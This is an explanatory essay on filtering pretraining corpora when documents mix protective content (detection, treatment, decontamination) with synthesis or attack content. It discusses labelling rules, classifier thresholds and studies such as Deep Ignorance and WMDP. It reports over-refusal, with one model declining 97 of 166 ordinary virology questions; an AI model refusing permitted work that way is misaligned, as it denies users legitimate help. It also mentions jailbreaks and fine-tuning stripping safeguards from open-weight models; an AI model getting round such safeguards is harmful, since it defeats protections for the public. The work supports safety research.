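# Filtering Documents That Mix Treatment or Detection Content with Synthesis Content

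## What a pretraining filter does and why mixed documents are hard for it

A pretraining filter removes or alters text before a developer first trains a language model on it. It is meant to keep the model from ever learning something dangerous, such as how to make a toxic agent, construct a pathogen or break into a computer network. Most text is easy to sort for this purpose, but mixed documents are hard because they contain both protective content, which helps people detect, diagnose, treat, decontaminate or defend against a hazard, and production content, which helps someone make or obtain it. A clinical review of a poison may spend twenty pages on symptoms and antidotes and one on manufacture. A threat report, in which a security company describes an attack it has investigated, may print detection rules next to the attack code they catch.

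### How text becomes knowledge

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training stores what the model learns in its weights (or parameters), which are billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model goes through a corpus, a huge collection of documents such as web pages, scientific papers, book chapters and code files, which developers gather mostly from the web. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely.

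Pretraining corpora now run to trillions of tokens, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Later stages mostly shape behaviour, such as following instructions, holding a conversation and declining certain requests. If a developer leaves a document out of the corpus, nothing in it affects the model's weights, but the model may still learn the same facts from another text.

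### Why remove text instead of teaching refusal

An alternative to filtering is to train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. This leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights, where a user can still get at it with a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get past the refusal) or with fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen text). Unlearning methods alter the weights to try to erase specific knowledge, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review several tests in which a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeated these methods too. They conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once it exists in the base model.

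This matters more for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A company that serves its model over the internet can screen inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it doesn't have those controls over copies that other people run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where nobody is monitoring them. Knowledge the model never learned, however, is missing from every copy, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never had. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes curating training data as a state-of-the-art way to keep open models benign after other people modify them.

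Lee, Han and Yun (2026) reject this trade in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They argue that filtering permanently destroys text with legitimate uses, and that a model refuses more precisely when it knows the material it has to refuse. Their experiments also show a weakness in ordinary refusal training, since one model that had gone through it refused 97 of 166 virology questions from a general-knowledge test. But their remedy keeps the hazardous knowledge in the weights, and they assume the provider never releases those weights. Rathi and Radford also found the opposite about refusal. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, they showed that models trained on a filtered corpus learned to refuse medical questions better than a model trained on the full corpus. The choice therefore remains open for closed models, but the case for filtering is much stronger for open-weight ones.

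Some developers already advertise this kind of filtering. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its new model. This may not strictly be a pretraining filter. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the model as a successor to Kimi K3 that was post-trained from the same base, so the cut probably affected only the later stages of training.

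### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Pretraining data can run to trillions of tokens, too many for people to read, so a program has to sort the documents. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic procedure as they ran it at Anthropic. A classifier, usually a small language model, scores each document for harmfulness. The developer removes every document that scores above a chosen threshold and pretrains a model from scratch on the rest.

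Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents. Twenty belong to the forget set, the text the developer wants the model not to learn from, and the other 980 to the retain set, the text it should still learn from. The classifier scores all 1,000 between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5 it flags 40 documents, 16 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged text that truly belongs to the forget set, here 16 out of 40, or 40%. Recall is the share of the forget set that the filter flags, here 16 out of 20, or 80%. The 24 harmless documents that go out with the 16 are collateral removal. Moving the threshold changes all of these numbers together:

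| Threshold | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | Recall | Forget-set documents left in | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 90% | 45% | 11 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 80% | 4 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 19 | 20% | 95% | 1 | 76 |

With a given classifier, a developer who wants to catch the last few dangerous documents must also remove more harmless ones. The harmless documents removed are those that most resemble the forget set. Chen and colleagues observed that an overly aggressive filter against weapons knowledge mainly damaged ordinary chemistry and biology.

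Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from the beginning.

### A filter at work: *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed public accounts of such a filter. Researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford posted it in August 2025 and published it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They tested whether removing text on dual-use biology before training would keep that knowledge out of a model even after an attacker trained it further. The filtered models learned much less of that biology and kept their general abilities. They still had less of this knowledge than the unfiltered model after an attack that trained them on about 300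 million tokens of text on the missing subject.

The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructional and specialist material. One model trained on the full corpus. For the others, the team first filtered the corpus with a keyword blocklist, in some versions followed by a classifier, and then let training run slightly past one full pass so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. Architecture and training settings were identical, which lets the team attribute differences in knowledge to the missing text.

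The researchers tested for proxy knowledge, meaning related facts that are less dangerous in themselves, rather than real weapons knowledge. They measured this with the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions that comes with matching collections of papers. The 24,453 papers in its biology forget set supplied the blocklist's terms and also served as the attacker's training material.

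The result is solid within its scope, and the team acknowledges its limits. The team deliberately kept the models weak, training them only until they passed 50% on the public biology questions and skipping instruction training. The models were also small. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters by Maier's account, about 400 times as many. Casper and colleagues mention a filter that OpenAI tried for its open-weight model gpt-oss and that proved ineffective. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small subset of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Production content consists mostly of precise facts, so filtering may work for it.

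A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. The paper treated this as a reason to combine filtering with other safeguards. Its lead author has since become more pessimistic. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models and that the paper may have been too optimistic. In 2025 he had played down the danger of models that look things up, because an attacker could do the same search without the model, but he changed his mind after a year of working with capable AI agents. Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model is still worthwhile, but filtering mixed documents means a developer must also consider what else the model loses.

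### One verdict for a text that deserves two

The conference version, *Deep Ignorance* (2026), illustrates the filter with three one-line texts. One begins to explain how to create a pathogen, one advises readers to cover a cough, and one identifies Albert Camus as a philosopher. The filter removes the first and keeps the other two. These decisions are uncontroversial, but none of the texts mixes treatment or detection content with synthesis content.

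A review article of 10,000 words might spend 300 words on how to make the agent and 9,700 on how to recognise and treat the poisoning. If the article scores below the threshold, a filter that judges whole documents keeps all of it, including the 300 words on synthesis. If it scores above, the filter removes all of it, and the model loses the 9,700 words on recognition and treatment. The usual precision measure hides this second loss. If the review was labelled as part of the forget set, removing it counts as a correct flag and raises precision, even though 97% of the deleted words were protective. Rathi and Radford describe the same effect in terms of tokens: to catch short harmful stretches, a document filter has to remove a lot of the benign text around them.

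The evidence suggests caution about tolerating the leak, even if it is only three hundred words in a corpus of hundreds of billions, because models can learn from small fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was trained on English text with an occasional French sentence inside an English document, yet researchers could get basic French out of it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran a more controlled test with a very small model and a corpus of simple stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the forget set. When the filter missed even a few of the Spanish stories, the model quickly began to learn Spanish. Neither case shows that one stray passage on manufacture would teach a model anything usable, since a language appears in many fragments and a particular technique may appear in few. But production content that leaks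 from one review will often leak from other reviews of the same agent.

Deletion also has defenders. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred on the side of removing too much, and Shilov and colleagues reported that their biology classifier had a precision of only 44% at 98% recall. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Deep Ignorance*, the EleutherAI team said it was surprised that losing around a tenth of the training data did so little harm on most benchmarks, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. That is a fair reading of broad tests of school subjects and common sense, but such tests are a poor way to tell whether a model can still help a doctor recognise one rare poisoning.

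Better classifiers will help only up to a point. O'Brien and colleagues expect that improving their filter's accuracy is a tractable engineering problem, and they are probably right for documents with one correct label. But a mixed document has no correct label as a whole, so even a classifier that identified all of its content correctly would still have to keep or drop the entire document.

Treatment or detection content is hard to separate perfectly from synthesis content because the two look alike. Lee and colleagues note that hazardous knowledge and the benign expertise around it share vocabulary, concepts and causal structure. They also found overlap when they mapped a model's internal states for two sets of questions, with 43% of the ordinary virology questions falling within the region that held 90% of the hazardous-biology ones. In computer security, harmful and benign content may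 be even more alike, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive work as an open question for filtering research.

Anyone who builds or judges a filter for such documents has six decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Recognise the mixed documents in the corpus, from features such as a section on preparation in the middle of a clinical review.
2. Label them, which takes a written rule for text that serves both purposes. O'Brien and colleagues set this problem aside and took the existing benchmark as their target.
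3. Choose the unit that gets a verdict: the whole document, a chunk of it, a passage or a single token.
4. Choose the action. The developer can delete the flagged text, blank it out, or leave it in place and control what the model learns from it.
5. Measure how much protective text went out along with the production content.
6. Test whether the trained model can still do defensive work. A small loss of text can take away the only good account of an antidote, and a large one may cost nothing if other documents say the same.

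## Recognising mixed documents: reviews, textbooks, patents and threat reports

Anyone looking for mixed documents in a corpus can start with review articles, textbooks, patents and threat reports. All four types combine protective and production content for ordinary reasons. Those reasons differ by type and largely determine where the production content appears and how easily a developer could remove it.

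O'Brien and colleagues point out that hazardous knowledge could also appear in other types of document, such as lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions. They had a language model rewrite scientific papers in such forms so that their classifier would learn to recognise them.

### Three degrees of mixture

The simplest mixed documents keep synthesis and detection in separate sections. A textbook, for example, might have one chapter on each. A developer who wanted a model to learn about detection but not synthesis could use the headings to find and remove the synthesis chapter, and the detection chapter would still make sense.

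Some documents mix subjects more finely, changing subject from one sentence to the next. Rathi and Radford give a harmless example from an article on hydroponic farming (growing plants without soil). The article moves from saving water to how sterile growing conditions reduce the risk of food poisoning, and then to saving energy. A developer can still separate these subjects, but only by filtering individual sentences, and some of the remaining sentences may refer to text that was removed.

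The finest mixture consists of shared facts, each of which is useful for both synthesis and treatment or detection. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) gives a joke example in YARA, a language in which analysts describe malicious files so that a scanner can find them. The rule detects a "Time-Wasting Virus" by searching for phrases such as "I'll fix it later". That phrase is part of the virus and also a means of detecting it, so a developer who deletes it as attack content also removes one of the rule's search phrases.

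Some facts in toxicology also serve both protective and harmful uses. For example, if a sentence states how quickly a hypothetical toxic agent breaks down in water, a cleaning crew can use it to work out how long to rinse, and someone making the agent can use it to work out how to store it. Removing the sentence would remove it for both uses, so the developer needs a labelling rule for which use takes priority.

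A single document can contain all three degrees of mixture, and often the same paragraph has both alternating sentences and shared facts.

### Reviews and textbooks

A review article summarises other researchers' published work on a subject, and its author tries to cover everything a specialist would expect. For a toxic agent, that includes its history, its effects on the body, detection, treatment and decontamination. It also includes how the agent has been made, which a thorough author may describe in its own section or in a few sentences of the history. Textbooks cover the same topics at greater length, in chapters rather than sections.

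Reviews and textbooks mostly keep production content in separate sections, which makes them the easiest of the four types to recognise and divide. A document with one heading on treatment and another on preparation deserves a closer look, but headings are less useful for deciding what to remove. Production content can turn up elsewhere, for example where the detection section explains how a laboratory obtained the sample it used to calibrate its instruments. A section on preparation may also contain very little, because reviews often summarise a method in a sentence and cite the original paper for the rest.

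Headings also help only if they are kept when the corpus is built. *RedSage* (Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues, 2026) collected text for a cybersecurity model and converted web pages to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, partly to preserve each page's structure. *Primus* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), another collection of cybersecurity text, by contrast split books into single-page samples, averaging about 450 tokens, and left out covers, tables of contents and appendices.

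When books are split up like this, a filter scores each page separately, so it never handles a textbook as a mixed document. Many pages will contain only treatment or only preparation content, which makes them easier to sort. But a page from the middle of a chapter may not show whether the chapter is about diagnosis or manufacture, and the table of contents that would have shown this is no longer attached.

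### Patents

Patents mix content partly because the law requires disclosure. An inventor must teach the public how to make and use an invention in return for the right to exclude others from using it for a limited time. Section 112(a) of title 35 of the US Code, as quoted by the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), requires the description to cover "the manner and process of making and using" the invention, in terms exact enough for a skilled person to do the same. According to USPTO guidance, courts test this by asking whether a skilled reader would need undue or unreasonable experimentation to make and use the invention.

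Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires an application to disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out (European Patent Office, *Article 83 Disclosure of the invention*). Rodrigues (2026) warns in *The quiet clause that can sink a patent* that a patent can fail on this point alone, citing four appeal cases from the European office. A cautious applicant therefore has reason to write more about methods than a journal would require.

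Broad claims increase the pressure to disclose. An older manual, the USPTO's *Training Materials for Examining Patent Applications*, describes an applicant who claimed live vaccines against any RNA virus in any animal. The court upheld the refusal because the evidence did not show that a skilled reader could produce everything the claims covered. However, the manual also notes that applicants need not disclose what people in the field already know, and do best to omit it, so a patent may leave out the hazardous step if it is common knowledge among chemists.

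In a patent on an antidote or a detector, the duty to disclose covers the antidote or the detector, so the patent is not necessarily full of production content. Instructions for making an antidote are protective content, even though they read like a recipe. The leading American case, *In re Wands* (1988), shows how closely protective content can resemble production content. It concerned a method for detecting a hepatitis B antigen, a molecule that reveals the infection. The text at issue was about producing the antibodies needed for this diagnostic method, and the court decided that a skilled reader could make them.

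A protective patent includes production content when the inventor needs the hazard to make or test the invention. For example, an antidote patent may explain how the inventors prepared the agent they tested the antidote against. An antidote may also resemble the agent chemically, so instructions for making one partly apply to the other. A filter that treats every synthesis procedure in these patents as hazardous will remove a lot of harmless chemistry, but judging a patent by its title may miss the hazardous procedures.

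Most of this material is in the patent's description, because the claims set the legal boundaries and, according to the USPTO manual, people look to the description to learn how to practise the invention. The worked examples are often numbered, which gives a developer clear places to cut. The general description is harder to divide because it may cover compounds, uses and methods of preparation in the same paragraph, alternating almost sentence by sentence.

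### Threat reports

Security companies and government agencies publish threat reports so that other organisations can spot the same attacker. Readers want indicators, such as the network addresses and file fingerprints that the attacker left behind, and detection rules that a scanner can run. They also need an account of what the attacker did because, as Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues note, addresses and fingerprints are useful only briefly, while descriptions of behaviour last longer. This account usually fills the body of the report, sometimes with pieces of the attacker's code, and the indicators and rules often come in tables or at the end.

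YARA rules are easy to find because each one opens with a fixed keyword and a name, followed by contents in curly braces. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues collected 8.4 million rules from 1,853 public code repositories with a simple program that searched for the opening and then the matching brace. They compared it with a full parser on a random tenth of the rules, and the two methods gave the same result every time. A developer could use the same method to locate threat reports in a corpus, or to mark detection rules as text that a filter should leave alone.

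Finding a rule does not separate its content from the description of the attack, though. Sigma is another widely used format, for rules that describe suspicious events in a computer's logs. *ThreatPilot* (2024), a paper on extracting information from threat reports, observes that the detection part of a Sigma rule essentially consists of the attacker's techniques, so the rule and the account of the attack contain the same information in different notations.

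Defenders also use descriptions of attacks to write detection rules. *From Threat Intelligence to Detection* (2026) describes a system that turns threat reports into Sigma rules. The paper calls this task extremely challenging to automate. Reports are often incomplete, so the system has to fill in missing details from outside knowledge bases. The paper also cites an earlier count in which only 60 of 193 attack patterns in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, had a matching Sigma rule. For the other 133, defenders had to work from descriptions of the attack.

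*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Foundation-Sec-8B, a model that Cisco built for security teams. Its developers deliberately increased the share of training text on attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures. After fine-tuning, the model beat a general model of similar size by over 10% at identifying attack techniques in threat reports. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra attack text, because the model had also trained on billions of tokens of other security material. Still, it would be odd to treat this kind of text as purely hazardous when developers of defensive tools choose to add it.

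Threat reports are probably the hardest of the four types to separate, because their prose is full of facts useful for both attack and detection. Working attack code often comes as a block, which a developer can cut out much like a section on production. Removing the prose, however, also removes the explanation of why the detection rules look for what they do.

Public rule collections would partly make up for reports lost to filtering, but Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues found them badly out of date. The median repository had gone 782 days without activity, and a rule typically took 4.2 years to spread from one repository to others. The original report may therefore be the only good text on a recent attack.

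### How common they are in training corpora

Nobody appears to have published a count of mixed documents in a training corpus. The available figures describe subjects and sources. They show that most of the four document types are present, but not how many documents are mixed.

Suryanto and colleagues ran a classifier over FineWeb, a public web corpus that they put at about 17.2 trillion tokens. The classifier identified about 125 million documents on cybersecurity, or 0.5% of the total, containing 89.8 billion tokens. Yu and colleagues did the same with their own classifier and cut-off and got 15.3 billion tokens. Some disagreement is unsurprising given the different methods, but a nearly sixfold gap on the simpler question of whether a text is about security suggests that estimates of mixed documents would vary even more.

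The specialist corpora are more informative about document types. *SecureBERT 2.0* (2025), which presents a language model for security text, lists security reports, vulnerability advisories, technical books and research papers among its training data. Suryanto and colleagues combined 4,032 texts on offensive techniques, averaging about 9,500 tokens each, with government security guidelines and a vulnerability database. They labelled whole sources as offensive or not, so the labels don't show what is mixed inside a document. Kassianik and colleagues trained their classifier only to tell security text from other text, and outsiders cannot check their corpus of 5.1 billion tokens because it is closed.

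Category names can also mislead. The hand-collected part of Yu and colleagues' corpus has 11,317 items under "Reports", but they average only 83 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph. Full threat reports are more likely to be among the 2,946 blog posts and news articles, which average 3,310 tokens, or on the websites of security companies. Neither this breakdown nor Suryanto and colleagues' has a category for patents, although a web crawl could easily contain some.

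Ordinary cleaning has already removed some of these documents from general corpora, for reasons unrelated to safety. The cleaning rules of C4, a web corpus, drop any document that contains a curly bracket, which would include a threat report with a YARA rule in it. Yu and colleagues turned off the bracket filter for this kind of text. Kassianik and colleagues decided against building on FineWeb. They found that its language filter would exclude useful descriptions of known vulnerabilities, because code, abbreviations and sentence fragments make security text look as if it isn't English. The threat reports left in a general corpus may therefore be the ones with the least code and the fewest detection rules.

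A corpus can contain millions of biomedical papers but few mixed documents if it holds only their abstracts, which have little room for a section on production. The final training mix of O'Brien and colleagues had 31.1 million academic documents averaging only about 370 tokens, which suggests that most were abstracts. One document their filter removed was the abstract of a review on whether infections play a part in Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The team looked at random samples of what the filter had removed and found that the academic texts were mostly biomedical, public health and virology papers. They did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus because labelling so much text was too hard, so they have no count of mixed documents.

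There is some indirect evidence that mixed documents are widespread. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered an educational web corpus by removing the most medical documents, which held 20% of its tokens. They then measured loss, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the correct answer. In their largest model, the filtering raised loss by 1.27 on medical questions, 0.44 on biology questions and only 0.03 on a broad set of other subjects. The removed text evidently taught biology as well as medicine, and they note that removing more text takes away more of both. But some of the removed documents may have been purely about biology, so we can't tell from this result what share was mixed.

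Roughly estimating how many documents are mixed would not take much work. Kassianik and colleagues tested their filters on 1,000 random documents and had a language model judge each one. If experts checked a random sample of the same size from the documents that a subject classifier flags, marking both kinds of content, a developer could estimate the mixed share to within about three percentage points. A developer should probably do this before choosing a filter. Judging whole documents may be good enough if only 1% of the flagged documents are mixed, but a share of 30% would justify a more precise method.

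### An invented review

Suppose a review of Agent A has 10,000 tokens in six sections, in this order:

| Section | Tokens | Share | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 1,500 | 15% | Background |
| Mechanism of toxicity | 2,000 | 20% | Background |
| Detection | 2,200 | 22% | Protective |
| Treatment | 2,700 | 27% | Protective |
| Decontamination | 1,000 | 10% | Protective |
| Production | 600 | 6% | Production |

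The protective sections total 5,900 tokens, nearly ten times as many as the production section. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all of the production content is in that last section, under its own heading, which is the easiest case for a developer.

The 3,500 tokens of background are also useful, because the section on mechanism explains what Agent A does in the body. A reader needs that to understand why the treatment works and which symptoms to expect first. A developer who counted only the 5,900 protective tokens would underestimate the loss from deleting this review.

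## Writing the labelling rule for text that is both protective and hazardous

The labels largely determine whether a classifier removes the Agent A review. A classifier learns from examples that people or another model have sorted into a forget set and a retain set, and developers judge it by how closely it reproduces that sorting on new examples. If the labellers put reviews like this one in the forget set, a more accurate classifier will remove it more reliably.

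### Three ways to label the same review

Under a one-match rule, a single hazardous passage puts the whole document in the forget set. Under a main-purpose rule, the labeller decides what the document is mostly for and labels all of it accordingly. A third option labels each passage separately. The table shows what happens to the review if a classifier reproduces the labels without error.

| Labelling rule | Label | Production tokens left in | Protective tokens removed |
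|---|---|---|---|
| One match | Forget | 0 of 600 | 5,900 of 5,900 |
| Main purpose | Retain | 600 of 600 | 0 of 5,900 |
| Passage by passage | Forget the production section, retain the rest | 0 of 600 | 0 of 5,900 |

Precision and recall would be perfect under all three rules, so neither can reveal a poor one.

The one-match rule is the easiest to apply because a labeller can stop reading at the first hazardous passage, without weighing it against the rest of the document. It suits a developer who worries more about letting hazardous text through than about losing useful text. It also makes the retain labels very clean, since a document gets one only if every passage in it is harmless.

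However, the rule is more likely to put long documents in the forget set. If 1% of the passages on a subject contain production content, scattered at random, an article of ten passages has about a 10% chance of containing at least one of them, and a textbook of a hundred passages has a 63% chance. Real production content tends to cluster, so the textbook figure is probably too high, but documents that cover their subject more thoroughly are still more likely to end up in the forget set. A labeller who wrongly flags one passage in a hundred will also put many textbooks there by mistake.

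The main-purpose rule protects clinical and defensive literature. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a similar rule to write the benchmark's questions. They focused mainly on offensive knowledge, because making a model forget defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could block beneficial uses. When some components of a cyberweapon had both offensive and defensive uses, they wrote questions about the primarily offensive components.

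Labelling by main purpose works better for a short question than for a long document. A reader can use a 600-token passage on production even if the author's purpose was protective. "Main" is also ambiguous. If an antidote patent spends more than half its length on preparing the agent, labellers who judge by length will put it in the forget set, while those who judge by intention will retain it. Judging by intention would also keep every threat report in the corpus, including those that print working attack code.

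Passage labels avoid both kinds of loss in the table, but they are more expensive to produce. *Multiple Instance Learning Networks for Fine-Grained Sentiment Analysis* (2017) lists the expense of labelling segments as a drawback of earlier methods. Passages can also be hard to judge out of context, and several that look harmless separately may together describe a synthesis method. Facts that serve both protective and hazardous uses remain a problem however small the labelled unit, even for Rathi and Radford, who label single tokens.

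Still, passage labels are probably worth some of the expense, because they let a developer change the rule later without paying experts to read everything again. The developer can work out a one-match label by checking whether any passage is hazardous, or a main-purpose label by comparing the lengths of the hazardous and protective passages. A developer who has only a label for the whole document can't work out the passage labels from it.

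### The prompt behind *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues used the one-match rule. They had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, label about 75,000 web documents that their blocklist had already flagged. Their prompt lists categories of hazardous biology and tells the model to label a document hazardous if it matches any point in any category. The model should also label borderline text hazardous and lean toward that label for technical text about COVID. The team published most of the prompt but redacted the categories.

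Withholding the precise list of what makes a biology text dangerous is a sensible precaution, since the list could help someone looking for such texts. But it also means outsiders can check only how the rule settles doubtful cases, not what it counts as dangerous.

Even with these instructions, Llama labelled only about 11% of the documents hazardous, so it evidently didn't flag every document that contained a suspicious term. It is harder to tell how Llama treated mixed documents, because the prompt asked only for a label. A long document labelled hazardous might contain one hazardous paragraph or be hazardous throughout. Asking Llama to copy out the passage that triggered the label would have taken little extra effort and given the team rough passage labels.

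The team noticed that discussion of the pandemic was a common source of false positives in the finished filter. For example, the filter removed a news report on oil prices that mentioned a new variant of the virus. The instruction about COVID may have contributed, although it covers only technical text and a report on oil prices isn't technical in the relevant sense.

### What a label on a whole paper cannot teach

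Llama's labels supplemented the ones that came with the WMDP benchmark, which the team called "Gold". The team tuned Llama's prompt to perform well on a held-out set that included Gold-labelled examples. The Gold labels cover two collections of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The forget set has 24,453 papers, and the retain set has 66,360 on general biology.

The forget set consists of the papers used to write the benchmark's questions. The retain set is a sample of papers from across biology, with the forget papers removed and the benchmark's hazardous topics excluded by keyword. Neither criterion requires anyone to judge a paper passage by passage. The benchmark's expert review covered only its questions. At least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and two more judged whether each biology or chemistry question was too sensitive to publish.

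A classifier trained on such labels has to work out for itself which parts of a forget paper matter. Researchers call this kind of problem multiple instance learning. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (2023) defines it with bags of instances, where only the bag has a visible label. If a bag holds *k* instances with hidden labels *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, each 0 or 1, the label of the bag is

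*ỹ* = max(*y*₁, …, *y*ₖ).

A bag is labelled 1 if any instance in it is labelled 1. If documents are bags and passages are instances, this is the one-match rule. A retain label implies that every passage is harmless, but a forget label implies only that at least one is hazardous. The paper describes learning to identify the positive instances as a harder goal than predicting the bag's label.

The labelling rule is hard to learn from examples because they may not contain enough information. If a thousand papers in the forget set each have a paragraph on symptoms and a paragraph on production, a classifier can label all of them correctly by relying on either paragraph. To learn that the symptoms were not the reason for the label, it needs papers in the retain set that discuss the same symptoms but not production.

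The retain set contains few such papers because keyword exclusion would tend to drop even a purely clinical paper that names a dangerous virus. A classifier trained only on the two collections could therefore do well by recognising the subject, and would then flag treatment papers too. This is an inference from how Li and colleagues chose the papers, and nobody seems to have tested it directly. Llama's labels should have helped, since they gave the classifier some 53,000 web documents that contained blocklisted terms but were labelled harmless.

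The rewritten papers added to the training set may also have made the problem worse. The set has about 15,000 forget papers and 45,801 versions of them rewritten as lectures, articles or exams, and each version keeps the label of its source. If the exam version of a mixed paper covers only diagnosis, the classifier learns to treat questions about diagnosis as hazardous.

Lee and colleagues scored each sentence in 5,000 of the forget papers by whether its wording was closer to keywords about manipulating organisms or to clinical keywords. At the threshold they used for their main results, 40.5% of the sentences counted as hazardous. If that were accurate, well over half the sentences in papers labelled hazardous would not be hazardous.

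The figure depends heavily on the threshold, though, ranging from 25% to 86% at the others they describe, and they acknowledge that the score is a keyword-based heuristic. In their example passage, the one marked sentence explains which immune cells keep the Epstein–Barr virus under control, which is not production content. The scores show that much of the wording in these papers is clinical, but they can't replace an expert's labels.

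Developers who adopt the WMDP collections also adopt some debatable decisions about treatment. Of the benchmark's 1,520 biology questions, 345 concern viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this research significantly benefits treatments such as gene therapy, but they included it because they believed widespread public access to the information would add little value and could do harm. A developer who wants a model to help with gene therapy might decide otherwise, and would then have to relabel the papers.

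Chemistry has no ready-made forget set, so anyone filtering reviews of toxic agents will have to write the labels from scratch. Li and colleagues wrote 412 chemistry questions but tried unlearning only on biology and computer security, because they were unsure that the benefits of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities.

### Anthropic's filter and its synthetic test

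Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents on which to test their classifiers. They wanted to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and in August 2025 they published a comparison of several methods:

- Constitutional classifiers work from a written description of harmful content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The team fine-tuned a small language model on labelled examples for one version. For another, they put the constitution in a prompt to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model.
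- Holdout-loss classifiers compare two models. One of them has been trained on harmful text or has examples of it in its prompt, so it predicts similar text better than an ordinary model does. A large gap between the two marks a document as harmful.
- FastText is a cheap method that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words.
- Name matching measures how densely a document mentions the entries on a list of dangerous names.

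To compare them, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the test documents. The harmless documents were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The harmful documents were answers to WMDP questions, written by a version of the model without the usual training to refuse.

The team scored every method except name matching, which they had designed to catch only some kinds of harm. They used F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and is high only when both are high. The prompted Sonnet classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned one at 0.94. Running Sonnet over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small classifier for the full scan. They also tried adding either the Sonnet classifier as a second step or name matching alongside the small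 classifier.

They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and the other on the same number of unfiltered examples. The small classifier worked best on its own. At a threshold of 0.939, it reduced accuracy on the WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points). Guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance (2.9 of 8.7 points).

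Scores on the MMLU chemistry and biology questions did not drop significantly at that threshold, and neither did scores on prose, code, mathematics or MMLU as a whole. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the unfiltered model had learned little about the hazardous subjects and none of these tests specifically covers antidotes, diagnosis or decontamination.

Adding name matching made no consistent difference. Adding the Sonnet classifier, which had performed best on the synthetic documents, made the filter ineffective, with accuracy on the hazardous questions slightly higher than with no filtering.

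Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones for a good score on one kind to carry over to the other. They add that harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from labelled examples. The first explanation is plausible, partly because the subject stayed the same while the kind of text the classifier had to judge changed. The harmful test documents were answers to WMDP questions, and the final evaluation also used WMDP questions.

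A lack of mixed examples may partly explain that difference, though this is an inference that Chen and colleagues do not discuss. Each synthetic document answered one question from either a harmless test or a hazardous one, so the test set probably contained few documents like a clinical review with a page on production in the middle. A classifier could score 0.96 on that set without having to classify such a review. If Sonnet classified real documents by their overall purpose, it may have labelled as harmless many mixed ones that the small classifier had flagged.

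Anthropic could check this by reading a sample of the documents on which the two classifiers disagreed and counting how many were mixed. The team did read some flagged documents and found that they matched what it wanted to remove. But reading flagged documents can't show what the filter missed, and a mixed document would count as a match however much protective text it contained.

### A procedure for labelling mixed documents

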